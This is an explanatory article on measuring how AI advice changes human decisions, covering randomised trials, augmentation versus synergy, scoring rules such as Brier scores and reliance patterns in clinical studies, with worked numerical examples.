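# Measuring whether AI assistance improves human decisions

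## What uplift is and which comparison defines it

Uplift is how much access to an AI system changes human performance, compared with a stated alternative. Doctors, judges, forecasters and programmers now make some decisions with advice from these systems, and researchers have begun to measure whether the advice improves those decisions, mostly with methods from medicine and economics. They compare what people decide with the AI to what the same people would have decided without it, which is the harder of the two to determine.

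### One decision, two possible results

A moderator at a travel website sees an AI system's opinion on whether a hotel review is fake, and she correctly marks the review as fake. The AI improved her decision only if she would have let the review through without it. Nobody can observe what she would have done, because she made the decision once, with the AI's opinion on her screen. Asking her to judge the same review again without the AI would not settle the question, because she now remembers the advice.

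Statisticians describe this situation with potential outcomes, the results that one decision would have under each condition. Write Y(1) for her score with the AI and Y(0) for her score without it, and give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The effect of the AI on this decision is then

effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

which is +1 if the AI rescued the decision, 0 if it made no difference and −1 if it led her astray. Only one of the two terms ever becomes visible. The other is the counterfactual.

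We can't observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for a single decision, but we can still estimate the average difference between them. The average of Y(1) − Y(0) over many people equals the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0), and those two averages can come from different people. One group works with the AI to give the average of Y(1), and another works without it to give the average of Y(0). This works only if the two groups are alike in everything else that affects their scores.

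Comparing users with non-users can mislead when people choose for themselves whether to use the AI, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of all moderators are careful and half are hasty. Careful moderators score 70% without the AI and 75% with it, while hasty ones score 40% without it and 60% with it. The true average effect is 12.5 percentage points. If only the careful moderators use the AI, comparing users with non-users gives 75 − 40 = 35 points, nearly three times the true effect. If only the hasty ones use it, the comparison gives 60 − 70 = −10 points, so the AI looks harmful even though it helps everyone.

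In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI, so each group contains, on average, the same mix of careful and hasty people. The AI group scores (75 + 60)/2 = 67.5%, the other group scores (70 + 40)/2 = 55%, and the difference is the correct 12.5 points. This works even if the researchers don't know who is careful or that carefulness matters. The control condition is what participants without the studied AI may use. It might be nothing, web search or their usual tools, and the size of the measured effect depends on which of these the researchers pick.

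Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run trials of AI assistance, and note in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that such trials rest on this framework. The notation also carries assumptions that are easy to miss. Y(1) must have one definite meaning, so "with the AI" cannot mean one model in March and another in May. One participant's score also must not depend on which group another participant is in. This assumption fails if somebody passes AI output to a colleague in the control group.

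Random assignment determines who has access to the AI, but some people with access may not use it. If half of the AI group never opens the tool and gains nothing, and the other half gains 20 points, the average effect of access is 10 points. An employer deciding whether to buy licences needs to know this average effect. The effect on those who use the tool is 20 points, but estimating it requires extra assumptions.

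The effect size is how large the difference between the groups is, either in the original units (percentage points, minutes) or on a common scale, often Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around those averages, with a correction for small samples. A gain of 14 points is a g of about 1 if the standard deviation is 14, and about 0.5 if it is 28. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The confidence interval shows how far chance in the assignment and sampling could have moved the estimate. If researchers repeated a trial many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect.

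### Human alone, AI alone, human with AI

Many AI systems can also make the decision without a human, which adds a third way of working to the two compared so far. "Does the AI help?" then becomes two questions, which can have different answers.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a statistical review of 106 experiments that reported results for all three ways of working, keep the two apart. Augmentation means that the human with AI does better than the human alone. Synergy, which many other papers call complementarity, means that the human with AI does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. In the supplement to the preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, the same three researchers write H, AI and HAI for the three levels of performance and define synergy as HAI > max(H, AI). The sizes follow by subtraction:

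augmentation = HAI − H

synergy = HAI − max(H, AI)

They illustrate the difference with two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. In one, participants judged whether reviews of Chicago hotels came from real guests or from people who had never stayed there. In the other, they sorted photographs of birds into ten species. The figures are the shares of correct answers that Vaccaro and colleagues report.

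| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 69 − 55 = +14 points | 69 − 73 = −4 points |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | 90 − 81 = +9 points | 90 − 81 = +9 points |

On the hotel reviews, people working alone did barely better than chance. The AI's advice raised their score by 14 points, but they wrongly overruled it often enough to score below the AI alone. On the birds, people alone did better than the AI, and people working with the AI did better than either alone.

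Synergy and augmentation are equal when the human alone is at least as good as the AI alone. When the AI is better, synergy equals augmentation minus the AI's lead, which for the reviews is 14 − 18 = −4. Synergy can therefore never exceed augmentation, and the larger the AI's lead, the more augmentation is needed for any synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues found augmentation but no synergy on average across their whole collection.

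The right measure depends on whether a human must make the decision. Augmentation fits cases where one must, because the law requires it or because handing the decision over would be unsafe or unethical. If a website's rules require a person to sign off on every removed review, its moderators can score 55% alone or 69% with the AI, so the AI is clearly worth having. The AI would score 73% alone, but the website can't use it that way. Synergy fits cases where the choice between human, AI and pair is open. A website free to automate can score 73%, so if it keeps the moderators involved, it loses four points and still has to pay their wages. For the bird task, both websites would choose the pair.

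The share of correct answers gives every mistake the same weight, but Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in settings such as radiology or bail, a few rare errors can do far more harm than the rest. So even where the choice is open, a human who slightly lowers average accuracy but catches the disastrous errors may still be worth including.

The example is clean partly because of how Cabrera and colleagues designed the study, but some details of the design affect how much we can conclude from it. They randomly assigned 225 online workers, 25 to each combination of task and condition, and had each one label 30 items. The "AI" was a mock-up whose outputs the researchers fixed in advance so that every participant saw 22 correct answers out of 30, or 73%, though the researchers told participants in the instructions that it was 90% accurate. Most of the errors were in two small groups of items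 for each task, such as very short reviews or two similar species of woodpecker.

There were also two AI conditions. Some participants saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw a note, on the error-prone items, about how often the AI is wrong on items of that kind. The 69% and the 90% appear to come from the participants who saw the notes. The 95% interval for their gain over people without AI is 6 to 22 points on the reviews, centered on 14, and 0 to 16 points on the birds. Cabrera and colleagues found no significant overall gain in either task for participants who saw only the AI's answer. "Human with AI" in the table therefore means a human with AI and a set of warnings about it, and the warnings may account for much of the gain.

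The −4 is also less certain than the +14, because the significance tests only compare groups of participants with one another and don't cover the gap between the pair and the AI alone. In a third task, which used satellite images, people alone scored about 90%, well ahead of the same mock AI. Neither AI condition significantly changed their overall accuracy, so being better than the AI evidently does not guarantee that a person gains from its advice.

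### Competing uses of the word

Augmentation is uplift over the human working alone, but people also use "uplift" in other senses. In the broad sense, used in a best-practice document by NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, uplift studies test whether an AI system improves a user's ability to carry out tasks relative to a status quo such as the internet. The tasks can be of any kind, from writing code to diagnosing a rash.

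In AI safety, "uplift" often refers only to help with harmful tasks. In a 2024 account of its methods, the UK's AI Safety Institute described human uplift evaluations as assessments of how bad actors might use advanced AI for such tasks, compared with existing tools such as internet search. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "harmful capability uplift" for the additional ability to cause harm that a user gets from a leading model beyond what conventional tools give. The subtraction is the same as before, but an evaluator studying biological weapons hopes for a result of zero rather than the large number a hospital would want.

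A further sense has no human in it. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, OpenAI seldom uses the word and, when it does, means the change in a model's own performance from one version to the next. This is a different quantity and can move independently of the others. Suppose a new version of the hotel-review system scores 83% alone where the old one scored 73%, and moderators, who trust it no more than its predecessor, still score 69% with it. The uplift between versions is 10 points. The moderators' uplift over working alone is 14 points, exactly as it was, and synergy has fallen from −4 to −14. (In machine learning there is also "uplift modelling", a technique for predicting which individuals will respond most to a treatment.)

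"Uplift" has so many meanings that saying a system "provides uplift", without defining the term, tells a reader very little. In the senses that concern people, the word has the further problem of implying improvement. Paskov and colleagues keep "human uplift study" because it is the standard label in policy circles, but they call it a misnomer, since not every such study finds that access to AI raises performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* goes further and avoids "uplift" as a main term, arguing that a word which presupposes improvement biases how researchers design, analyse and report their studies. It recommends "treatment effect", which does not imply a direction.

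Some evidence supports the worry about reporting. Vaccaro and colleagues tested their collection for publication bias and found signs that it favoured experiments in which the human-AI pair beat the human alone. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of human and AI. They suggest that researchers and journals may be mainly interested in augmentation, meaning whether the pair beats the human alone.

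Negative effects also occur in practice. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, a mock AI was right only one time in five on one pair of woodpecker species. Participants who saw its answers without the notes did significantly worse on that pair than participants without AI, who could tell the birds apart.

Another reason to let uplift go below zero is that the trial measures gains minus losses, which can be negative. The +14 on the hotel reviews is a net figure. The AI could have corrected 14 of every 100 decisions and spoiled none, or corrected all 45 that people get wrong alone and spoiled 31 that they get right alone, or anything in between. A comparison of two group averages cannot separate these cases, because it never observes the same decision both with and without the AI. If uplift meant only the gains, it would be somewhere between 14 and 45, and the trial could not determine where.

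The word "uplift" can stay as long as its definition allows for zero or negative effects and whoever uses it names the comparison. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a template that covers the population, the form of AI access, the outcome, the alternative, the estimate with its interval, and the period. The hotel-review result would read roughly like this: among online workers in the United States, access to a mock AI with 73% accuracy, plus notes on its weak spots, raised accuracy on 30 hotel reviews by about 14 percentage points (95% interval 6 to 22), compared with no assistance, in a session of about 15 minutes.

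## How to score the quality of a decision

An uplift estimate is a difference between two scores, so it depends on how decisions are scored. In the hotel-review experiment, the score was the share of correct answers. Scoring the same decisions differently can change the size of the uplift and even turn a gain into a loss. Scoring is hardest when the decision-maker can't know the outcome in advance, because a sensible decision may then have a bad result.

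### Good decisions and lucky outcomes

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students a set of medical decisions to rate. In one, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

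Without the operation, the man can expect to live 10 more years. With it, he can expect 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years, if the figure of 70 applies to patients who survive the surgery. By that measure the operation is the better choice, and it is equally good in both versions because the physician knew the same things each time. Yet the students showed what Baron and Hershey call outcome bias. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

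*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports the same effect in a larger sample. The study repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings were 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher when the surgery succeeded than when it failed, a large effect by the usual convention. The effect was somewhat smaller, but still present, among people who said that outcomes should not count.

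Decision analysis, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, treats the distinction between a good decision and a good outcome as elementary. Ward Edwards, whom Baron and Hershey quote, wrote that a decision is "a bet", to be judged by its stakes and odds. Ronald Howard, who coined the field's name according to OR/MS Today's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026), also rejected judging a decision by its outcome.

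Baron and Hershey still accept outcomes as evidence of a decision's quality when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, and when a series of similar decisions can reveal the odds. Trials of AI assistance depend on such series. One death is weak evidence about a physician's judgement, but over 1,000 operations luck largely averages out, and better decisions show up as better results. But researchers need to see the results, and usually nobody sees how the rejected option would have turned out.

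### Accuracy and the cost of a mistake

Suppose doctors screen 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. Without AI, the doctors miss 30 of the ill patients and raise 90 false alarms among the healthy. That makes 120 mistakes, or an accuracy of 88%. With AI, they miss 40 and raise 45 false alarms, which makes 85 mistakes, or an accuracy of 91.5%. Measured by accuracy, the uplift is 3.5 percentage points.

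The doctors with AI raised 45 fewer false alarms and missed 10 more ill patients. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A loss is a number stating how bad a decision is, given what turns out to be true. Let a correct decision have a loss of 0, a false alarm a loss of 1 and a miss a loss of c. The totals are then

without AI: 30c + 90

with AI: 40c + 45

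The total with AI is higher when 10c is greater than 45, so the decisions made with AI are worse if a miss is more than 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Total loss without AI | Total loss with AI | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 85 | With AI |
| 2 | 150 | 125 | With AI |
| 4.5 | 225 | 225 | Equal |
| 9 | 360 | 405 | Without AI |
| 19 | 660 | 805 | Without AI |

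Accuracy corresponds to the top row, where both mistakes count as equally bad. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) argues that people rarely believe this. In criminal sentencing, for instance, it would mean treating wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. When a condition is rare, doing nothing can also score well on accuracy. A doctor who declared all 1,000 patients healthy would be right 90% of the time, more often than the doctors working without AI, but would miss every ill patient.

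One way to find c is to ask how likely an illness must be before a doctor would act on it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common recommendation is to perform advanced surgery when that chance is at least 10%. At exactly 10%, a doctor who follows this rule is indifferent between operating and not operating, so a 10% chance of a miss weighs as much as a 90% chance of needless surgery. This means 0.1 × c = 0.9 × 1, so c = 9. For any threshold t, the same reasoning gives c = (1 − t)/t.

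Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds for ADNEX between 5% and 40%, which correspond to c from 19 down to 1.5. If doctors disagreed as widely about the screening example, those with thresholds below about 18% would consider the AI harmful and those with higher thresholds would consider it helpful. Adding more patients to the trial would not settle this, because the doctors disagree about values. A trial can serve all of them by reporting misses and false alarms separately, along with the c at which the AI changes from helpful to harmful.

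Medical researchers often express the same comparison as net benefit, which is (ill patients found − false alarms/c) / total patients. At c = 9, the doctors' net benefit is (70 − 10)/1,000 = 0.060 without AI and (60 − 5)/1,000 = 0.055 with it. Using the AI therefore did as much harm as missing five more ill patients per 1,000 with no change in false alarms.

### Scoring a probability

A yes-or-no answer conceals how sure the person was. If researchers ask for a probability, they can use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the event:

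Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers average the score over many forecasts. Lower is better, 0 is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

If an event happens, forecasts of 90% and 60% get Brier scores of 0.01 and 0.16, where lower is better. If it doesn't happen, they get 0.81 and 0.36. Measuring accuracy would count both forecasts as a "yes" and score them the same.

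If the true chance of the event is 70%, the 90% forecast has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and the 60% forecast has one of 0.22. A forecast of 70% has the best expected score, 0.21. This kind of score is called proper, which means that people can't improve their expected score by stating something other than what they believe. The 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The remaining 0.04 and 0.01 are the squared distances of the two forecasts from the true chance, and they reflect judgement. On a single event, luck can easily hide these differences, since the 90% forecast, though worse, scores better whenever the event happens.

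Brier scores can be compared only when they come from the same questions. If 10% of patients have a disease, a doctor who knows only that and answers 10% for everyone scores 0.09. If half of patients have it, a doctor who knows only that and answers 50% for everyone scores 0.25. A trial avoids this problem by giving both groups the same cases.

Flores and colleagues explain that the Brier score also equals, up to a constant factor, a person's average loss over every possible ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm. This assumes the person acts at the threshold that matches each ratio. The average is useful when nobody knows who will use the forecasts or what they will care about. Critics in medicine reply that it includes ratios no clinician would accept, so Flores and colleagues propose a version that covers only a plausible range, such as thresholds from 5% to 20%.

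The log loss, a common alternative to the Brier score, penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A 99% forecast for an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, while the log loss has no maximum.

Probabilities are also more useful to later readers, who can apply their own thresholds. Researchers seldom score probabilities, at least when they test models without people. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three, and fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score.

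### What makes a decision problem well defined

To call a decision bad, a researcher must be able to identify the best one. According to *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025), this requires a well-defined decision problem, which has possible states of the world, actions to choose from, information about which state is likely, and a payoff for each combination of action and state.

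Their example is a traveller deciding whether to book a flight. The states are "delayed" and "on time", the actions are "book" and "don't book", and the information includes an AI's prediction. Booking earns 0.5 if the flight is on time and −1 if it is delayed. Not booking earns −0.5 if the flight is on time and 0.8 if it is delayed. If the chance of a delay is p, the expected payoffs are

book: 0.5 − 1.5p

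don't book: −0.5 + 1.3p

so the traveller should book whenever p is below about 36%. If she books at 30% and the flight is late, she loses a point but has decided correctly.

These four elements also determine the rational benchmark, the best expected result that an ideal decision-maker could reach with the same information. Suppose the AI correctly gives half of all flights a 20% chance of delay and the other half 60%. An ideal traveller books the flights with a 20% chance, for an expected result of 0.20, and avoids the others, for 0.28. The benchmark is the average, 0.24. Without the AI, she would know only that 40% of flights are late, and her best policy would be never to book, for an expected 0.02. The AI's information is therefore worth at most 0.22. If participants with the AI average 0.13, they score 0.11 above that policy, which is half of the possible gain.

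The ideal traveller makes the choice that turns out right on only 70% of flights (80% of the first kind and 60% of the second). A study that scored participants against 100% would count unavoidable bad luck as human error. Hullman and colleagues found that researchers rarely compare people with the best attainable result, even when their study design allows it.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures performance on AI-assisted decisions between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the performance of the human alone or the AI alone, whichever is better, and a human-AI pair must beat it to show synergy. The ceiling is the rational benchmark, which is how well a rational person would do if they saw the case and both the human's and the AI's recommendations, then chose which to follow. If the human and the AI tend to fail on the same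 cases, and nothing in a case shows which of them to trust, the ceiling is barely above the floor. A lack of synergy in a trial then reflects the task, and better training for the participants would hardly help.

Hullman and colleagues accept that people don't reason like ideal statisticians, so they use the benchmark to evaluate decisions rather than to predict behaviour. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) takes the same position. Researchers who want a less demanding benchmark can build human limits into it, as *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) does with a computed benchmark for complex settings. The question then becomes whether people do as well as a mind with limited capacity could.

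### Studies that blame people without telling them the task

Researchers often conclude that people use AI advice badly, for instance by following it too readily. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021, to see whether participants had enough information to work out the best decision. Seven of the experiments dealt with perceptions or tastes, which have no correct answer. Researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions from all of the other 39, but participants had enough information in only 10, and in three of those only under some conditions. Participants had too little information in another 25, and the remaining four were not described in enough detail to tell.

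Only 7 of the 39 experiments clearly evaluated participants by the same rule that determined their pay, and 14 paid everyone a flat amount however well they decided. This can make reasonable behaviour look like a mistake. A doctor in the screening example who dreads missing an illness will accept more false alarms. If the researchers score her on accuracy without telling her beforehand, they will record her caution as poor judgement.

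The review is limited because all of its experiments predate ChatGPT, and because two coauthors split the experiments between them and discussed only the difficult ones together. It also weakens claims about bias more than claims about uplift. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised comparison can show that an AI raised accuracy even if participants never learned the scoring rule, though such a comparison can't show that the people without AI decided badly.

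Some researchers deliberately leave payoffs and probabilities unspecified because this seems more realistic. In practice, doctors have no table of payoffs, and they judge what is likely from experience. An experiment that supplies every probability may end up testing arithmetic and excluding the knowledge that makes an experienced doctor worth consulting.

Some work is also hard to specify. In a reply to Jessica Hullman's blog post on the debate, a reader who studies hospital patients whose condition suddenly worsens wrote that the possible actions range from hanging a bag of fluids to calling an emergency team. It is notoriously hard to establish what would have happened otherwise. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adds that results from short artificial tasks may not carry over to real work.

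Hullman replies that leaving details of the decision unspecified does not make an experiment more realistic. Participants don't face real consequences, such as losing a patient or missing a flight, so they fill the gaps by guessing what the researchers want. The resulting mix of guesses may not resemble any real setting. She and her colleagues suggest other ways to include people's knowledge in the experiment. Researchers can record each participant's own prediction before showing the AI's, and count it as part of the available information. They can also run a first study to learn what practitioners value, then state those values as payoffs in a second.

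Her reply is convincing when researchers claim that people misused advice, because that claim requires a standard those people could have met. It matters less for a hospital that wants to know whether access to an AI reduces missed illnesses. Studying doctors with real patients and a loosely defined task may then be better, as long as the hospital can count the missed illnesses.

### Grading open-ended answers

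Much AI-assisted work produces a text, such as a treatment plan or a legal memo, that has no single right answer. Researchers then ask experts to grade the text, usually with a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain. This lets researchers score realistic work, but an AI can raise the grade without improving the judgement behind the text. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* names fluency and verbosity as two ways this happens.

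Suppose a rubric gives up to 6 points for the right diagnosis and tests and up to 4 for a clear explanation. A doctor working alone gets 3 + 2 = 5. With an AI that polishes her writing, she gets 3 + 4 = 7, a measured uplift of 2 points, but her patient receives the same diagnosis and tests. Longer answers can also raise scores without improving decisions. If graders give credit for naming the right disease and deduct nothing for wrong ones, a doctor whose AI lists twelve diseases can outscore a doctor who names the three she considers likely.

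A rubric can also be too narrow. If it covers only the written plan, and the AI mainly helps with writing plans, the trial will miss any harm to the rest of the work, such as the questions the doctor asks the patient.

If graders don't know which answers came from the AI group, their opinions about AI can't affect the marks, at least until they start to recognise its style. Polished writing can still affect the marks, however. One remedy is to ask every participant for a short decision in a fixed format, such as a diagnosis, a next test and a probability, and to grade that separately from the prose. Another is to have an editor put all the answers into the same plain style first, though the editor may repair or lose some of the content. Graders also should not know how the case turned out, because outcome bias would affect their marks as it affected Baron and Hershey's students.

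Having two people grade each answer shows how much the marks depend on the grader. Agreement does not prove that the marks are right, since both graders can overrate a wrong answer because it is well written.

Using several outcome measures helps when they can give different results. In the rubric example, separate marks would have shown a gain of 2 for clarity and 0 for medical content. Three rubrics that all reward length would give similar scores and still be wrong. Adding measures also makes chance findings more likely. If an AI has no effect and researchers test ten independent measures at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Researchers can limit this by naming the main measure before they see any data. That measure should assess the decision as directly as possible, which rules out users' satisfaction and the amount of text they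 produce.

### Time, effort and confidence

An AI that doesn't improve decisions may still be worth using if it saves time. Suppose the AI in the screening example also saves two minutes per patient, or about 33 hours per 1,000 patients. A hospital could use those hours for second readings and perhaps catch some of the ten extra misses. A single score combining speed and accuracy would hide this option, so time should be reported separately. Speed is also a poor substitute for quality, because people may decide quickly by working efficiently or by skipping checks.

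Effort is ambiguous in the same way. Researchers can ask participants how demanding the work was, or count how many records a doctor opened before she decided. If she opened fewer with AI, the AI may have spared her a pointless search, or she may have stopped checking. Researchers also need her error rate to tell which happened.

Confidence is well placed if it matches how often a person is right and is higher on the cases she gets right. The match is called calibration, and it can be poor even when cases are ranked well. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, which estimates the probability that a tumour is malignant, on 894 patients. When a malignant tumour was paired with a benign one, ADNEX gave the malignant one the higher probability in 91% of pairs. But there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied.

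People's confidence can go wrong in similar ways. Imagine three doctors who are each right on 75% of cases. The first says she is 90% sure every time, and her confidence has a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. The second says 75% every time and scores 0.19. She is calibrated, but nobody can tell from her confidence which cases are doubtful. The third is 95% sure on half of her cases and 55% sure on the rest, is right at those rates, and scores 0.15. Her hospital can send the doubtful half to a colleague. If an AI made her 90% sure of every case while her accuracy stayed at 75%, the hospital would no longer know which cases needed a second look.

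## How AI advice turns into better or worse decisions

Advice affects a person's score only by changing her answers, so its effect depends on which answers she changes. Researchers can observe these changes by recording each answer before and after she sees the advice.

### Counting the switches

Suppose doctors judge 1,000 yes-or-no cases. For each one, they write down their own answer, look at the AI's answer, and then decide. Their first answers compare with the AI's as follows.

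| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 620 | 130 | 750 |
| Doctor wrong | 180 | 70 | 250 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The doctor and the AI agree in 690 cases, 620 where both are right and 70 where both are wrong. If doctors always keep an answer that the AI shares, advice can change the result only in the other 310. Say they switch to the AI's answer in 120 of the 180 cases where only the AI is right, and in 50 of the 130 cases where only they are right. They end with

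620 + 120 + (130 − 50) = 820

right decisions, 70 more than they would make alone and 20 more than the AI would make alone. Every right switch adds one correct decision to the original 750 and every wrong switch removes one, so

uplift = right switches − wrong switches = 120 − 50 = 70

The same AI can help one group of doctors and harm another, depending on when they switch.

| Doctors | Right switches (of 180) | Wrong switches (of 130) | Right decisions | Compared with doctors alone | Compared with AI alone |
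|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 120 | 50 | 820 | +70 | +20 |
| Trusting | 120 | 100 | 770 | +20 | −30 |
| Misled | 60 | 80 | 730 | −20 | −70 |

The misled doctors would have done better without the AI, even though it is more accurate than they are.

Doctors could get at most 930 cases right, by switching to the AI's answer in all 180 cases where only the AI is right and in none of the 130 where only they are right. To do this, they would have to know who is right in every disagreement. If nothing in a case indicates who is right, even the rational benchmark is below 930.

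Recording people's answers before they see the AI's advice shows how many wrong decisions the advice corrected and how many right ones it made wrong, which a comparison of two group averages can't show. But these first answers are an imperfect substitute for a control group, because a doctor who has committed to an answer may be less willing to change it.

### Eight patterns and the conditions for synergy

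A person's first answer, the AI's answer and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) names each combination and calls them reliance patterns. The last column gives the counts for the selective doctors.

| First answer | AI | Final answer | Name | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
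| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental reliance | 70 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Detrimental self-reliance | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Beneficial over-reliance | 120 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental over-reliance | 50 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Beneficial self-reliance | 80 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
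| Right | Right | Right | Beneficial reliance | 620 |

Some of the terms are confusing. "Beneficial over-reliance" means switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, but most researchers use "overreliance" only for following wrong advice.

Two conditions determine whether the pair achieves synergy, as long as people keep the answers on which they and the AI agree. Algorithmic Correction means that when people side with the AI against their own first answer, they are right more often than wrong. For the selective doctors, that is 120 against 50. Human Correction means that when people stick to their own answer against the AI, they are right more often than wrong, here 80 against 60. Campagner and colleagues prove that synergy then occurs exactly when both conditions hold. The proof amounts to two subtractions:

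final score − human alone = right switches − wrong switches

final score − AI alone = right refusals − wrong refusals

Here, refusing advice means keeping one's own answer when the AI disagrees. The trusting doctors pass the first test (120 versus 100) but fail the second (30 versus 60), so they show augmentation but not synergy.

People sometimes abandon an answer that the AI shares, perhaps because the agreement makes them look again. Both lines then gain an extra term, the number of shared wrong answers they correct minus the number of shared right answers they spoil. In one study, seven orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures on X-rays corrected 10 shared mistakes and spoiled 16 shared right answers, a net loss of six correct decisions out of 288. But they made 38 right switches and 5 wrong ones, and 45 right refusals and 9 wrong ones. Their accuracy rose from 79% to 88%, while the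 AI alone scored 78%.

Researchers often describe the goal as appropriate reliance, which Campagner and colleagues define as accepting right advice more often than rejecting it, and rejecting wrong advice more often than accepting it. Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee synergy. If doctors accepted right advice in 100 of the 180 cases and rejected wrong advice in 70 of the 130, they would meet both but make 620 + 100 + 70 = 790 right decisions, ten fewer than the AI alone.

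The X-ray study is one of seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed. In all seven, clinicians gave a diagnosis, received the AI's, and then made a final decision. The last two columns below are calculated from the published counts and cover only cases where the clinician and the AI disagreed.

| Study | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI | Switched when AI was right | Switched when AI was wrong |
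|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 9% |
| Heart recordings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 14% |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Small-bowel inflammation, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 15% |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 22% |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 36% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 10% |

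Final decisions were more accurate than first diagnoses in every study. Synergy appeared only in the last three, where the AI alone was slightly worse than the clinicians. In the other four, the AI alone was better than the clinicians, and Human Correction failed. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that people come to rely too much on a strong AI and stop correcting its mistakes.

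The counts fit that explanation poorly. Across the four studies without synergy, clinicians rejected correct advice in 1,339 of 2,016 cases (about two-thirds) and accepted wrong advice in 169 of 1,188 (about one in seven). Most of their mistakes in using the advice therefore came from trusting themselves too much. The study design may have encouraged this, since clinicians had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the advice, and the AI in all four studies was simulated.

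The more accurate an AI is compared with the people it advises, the more cases there are in which only the AI is right, and in each of these people may wrongly reject its advice. This is also part of the reason people can end up less accurate than the AI even when they are as good at spotting its errors as before.

### Relying too much and choosing the wrong cases

The trusting doctors show why overreliance is hard to diagnose. They accepted wrong advice 100 times and refused right advice 60 times, which looks like overreliance. Yet if they had followed the AI in every case, they would have made 800 right decisions instead of 770, which suggests underreliance. Guo and colleagues found the same contradiction in published studies and trace it to a definition that mixes the ability to choose how often to follow the AI with the ability to choose in which cases to follow it.

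They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which a person follows the AI. The selective doctors follow it in 170 of 310 disagreements, or 55%. Guo and colleagues then ask how well an ideal decision-maker would do if she had to follow the AI exactly that often but could choose the cases. Write R for the rational benchmark, Rm for the best score at the person's own reliance level, and B for the score she actually achieves. Her total loss, R − B, splits into two parts:

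reliance loss = R − Rm

discrimination loss = Rm − B

Suppose first that an ideal decision-maker could always tell who is right, so that R is 930. If she switched 170 times, every switch would be in one of the 180 cases where only the AI is right, and she would score 620 + 170 + 130 = 920. The selective doctors' reliance loss is therefore 10 decisions, and their discrimination loss is 100.

| Doctors | Switches (of 310) | Best score with that many switches | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
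|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 170 | 920 | 10 | 100 |
| Trusting | 220 | 890 | 40 | 120 |
| Misled | 140 | 890 | 40 | 160 |

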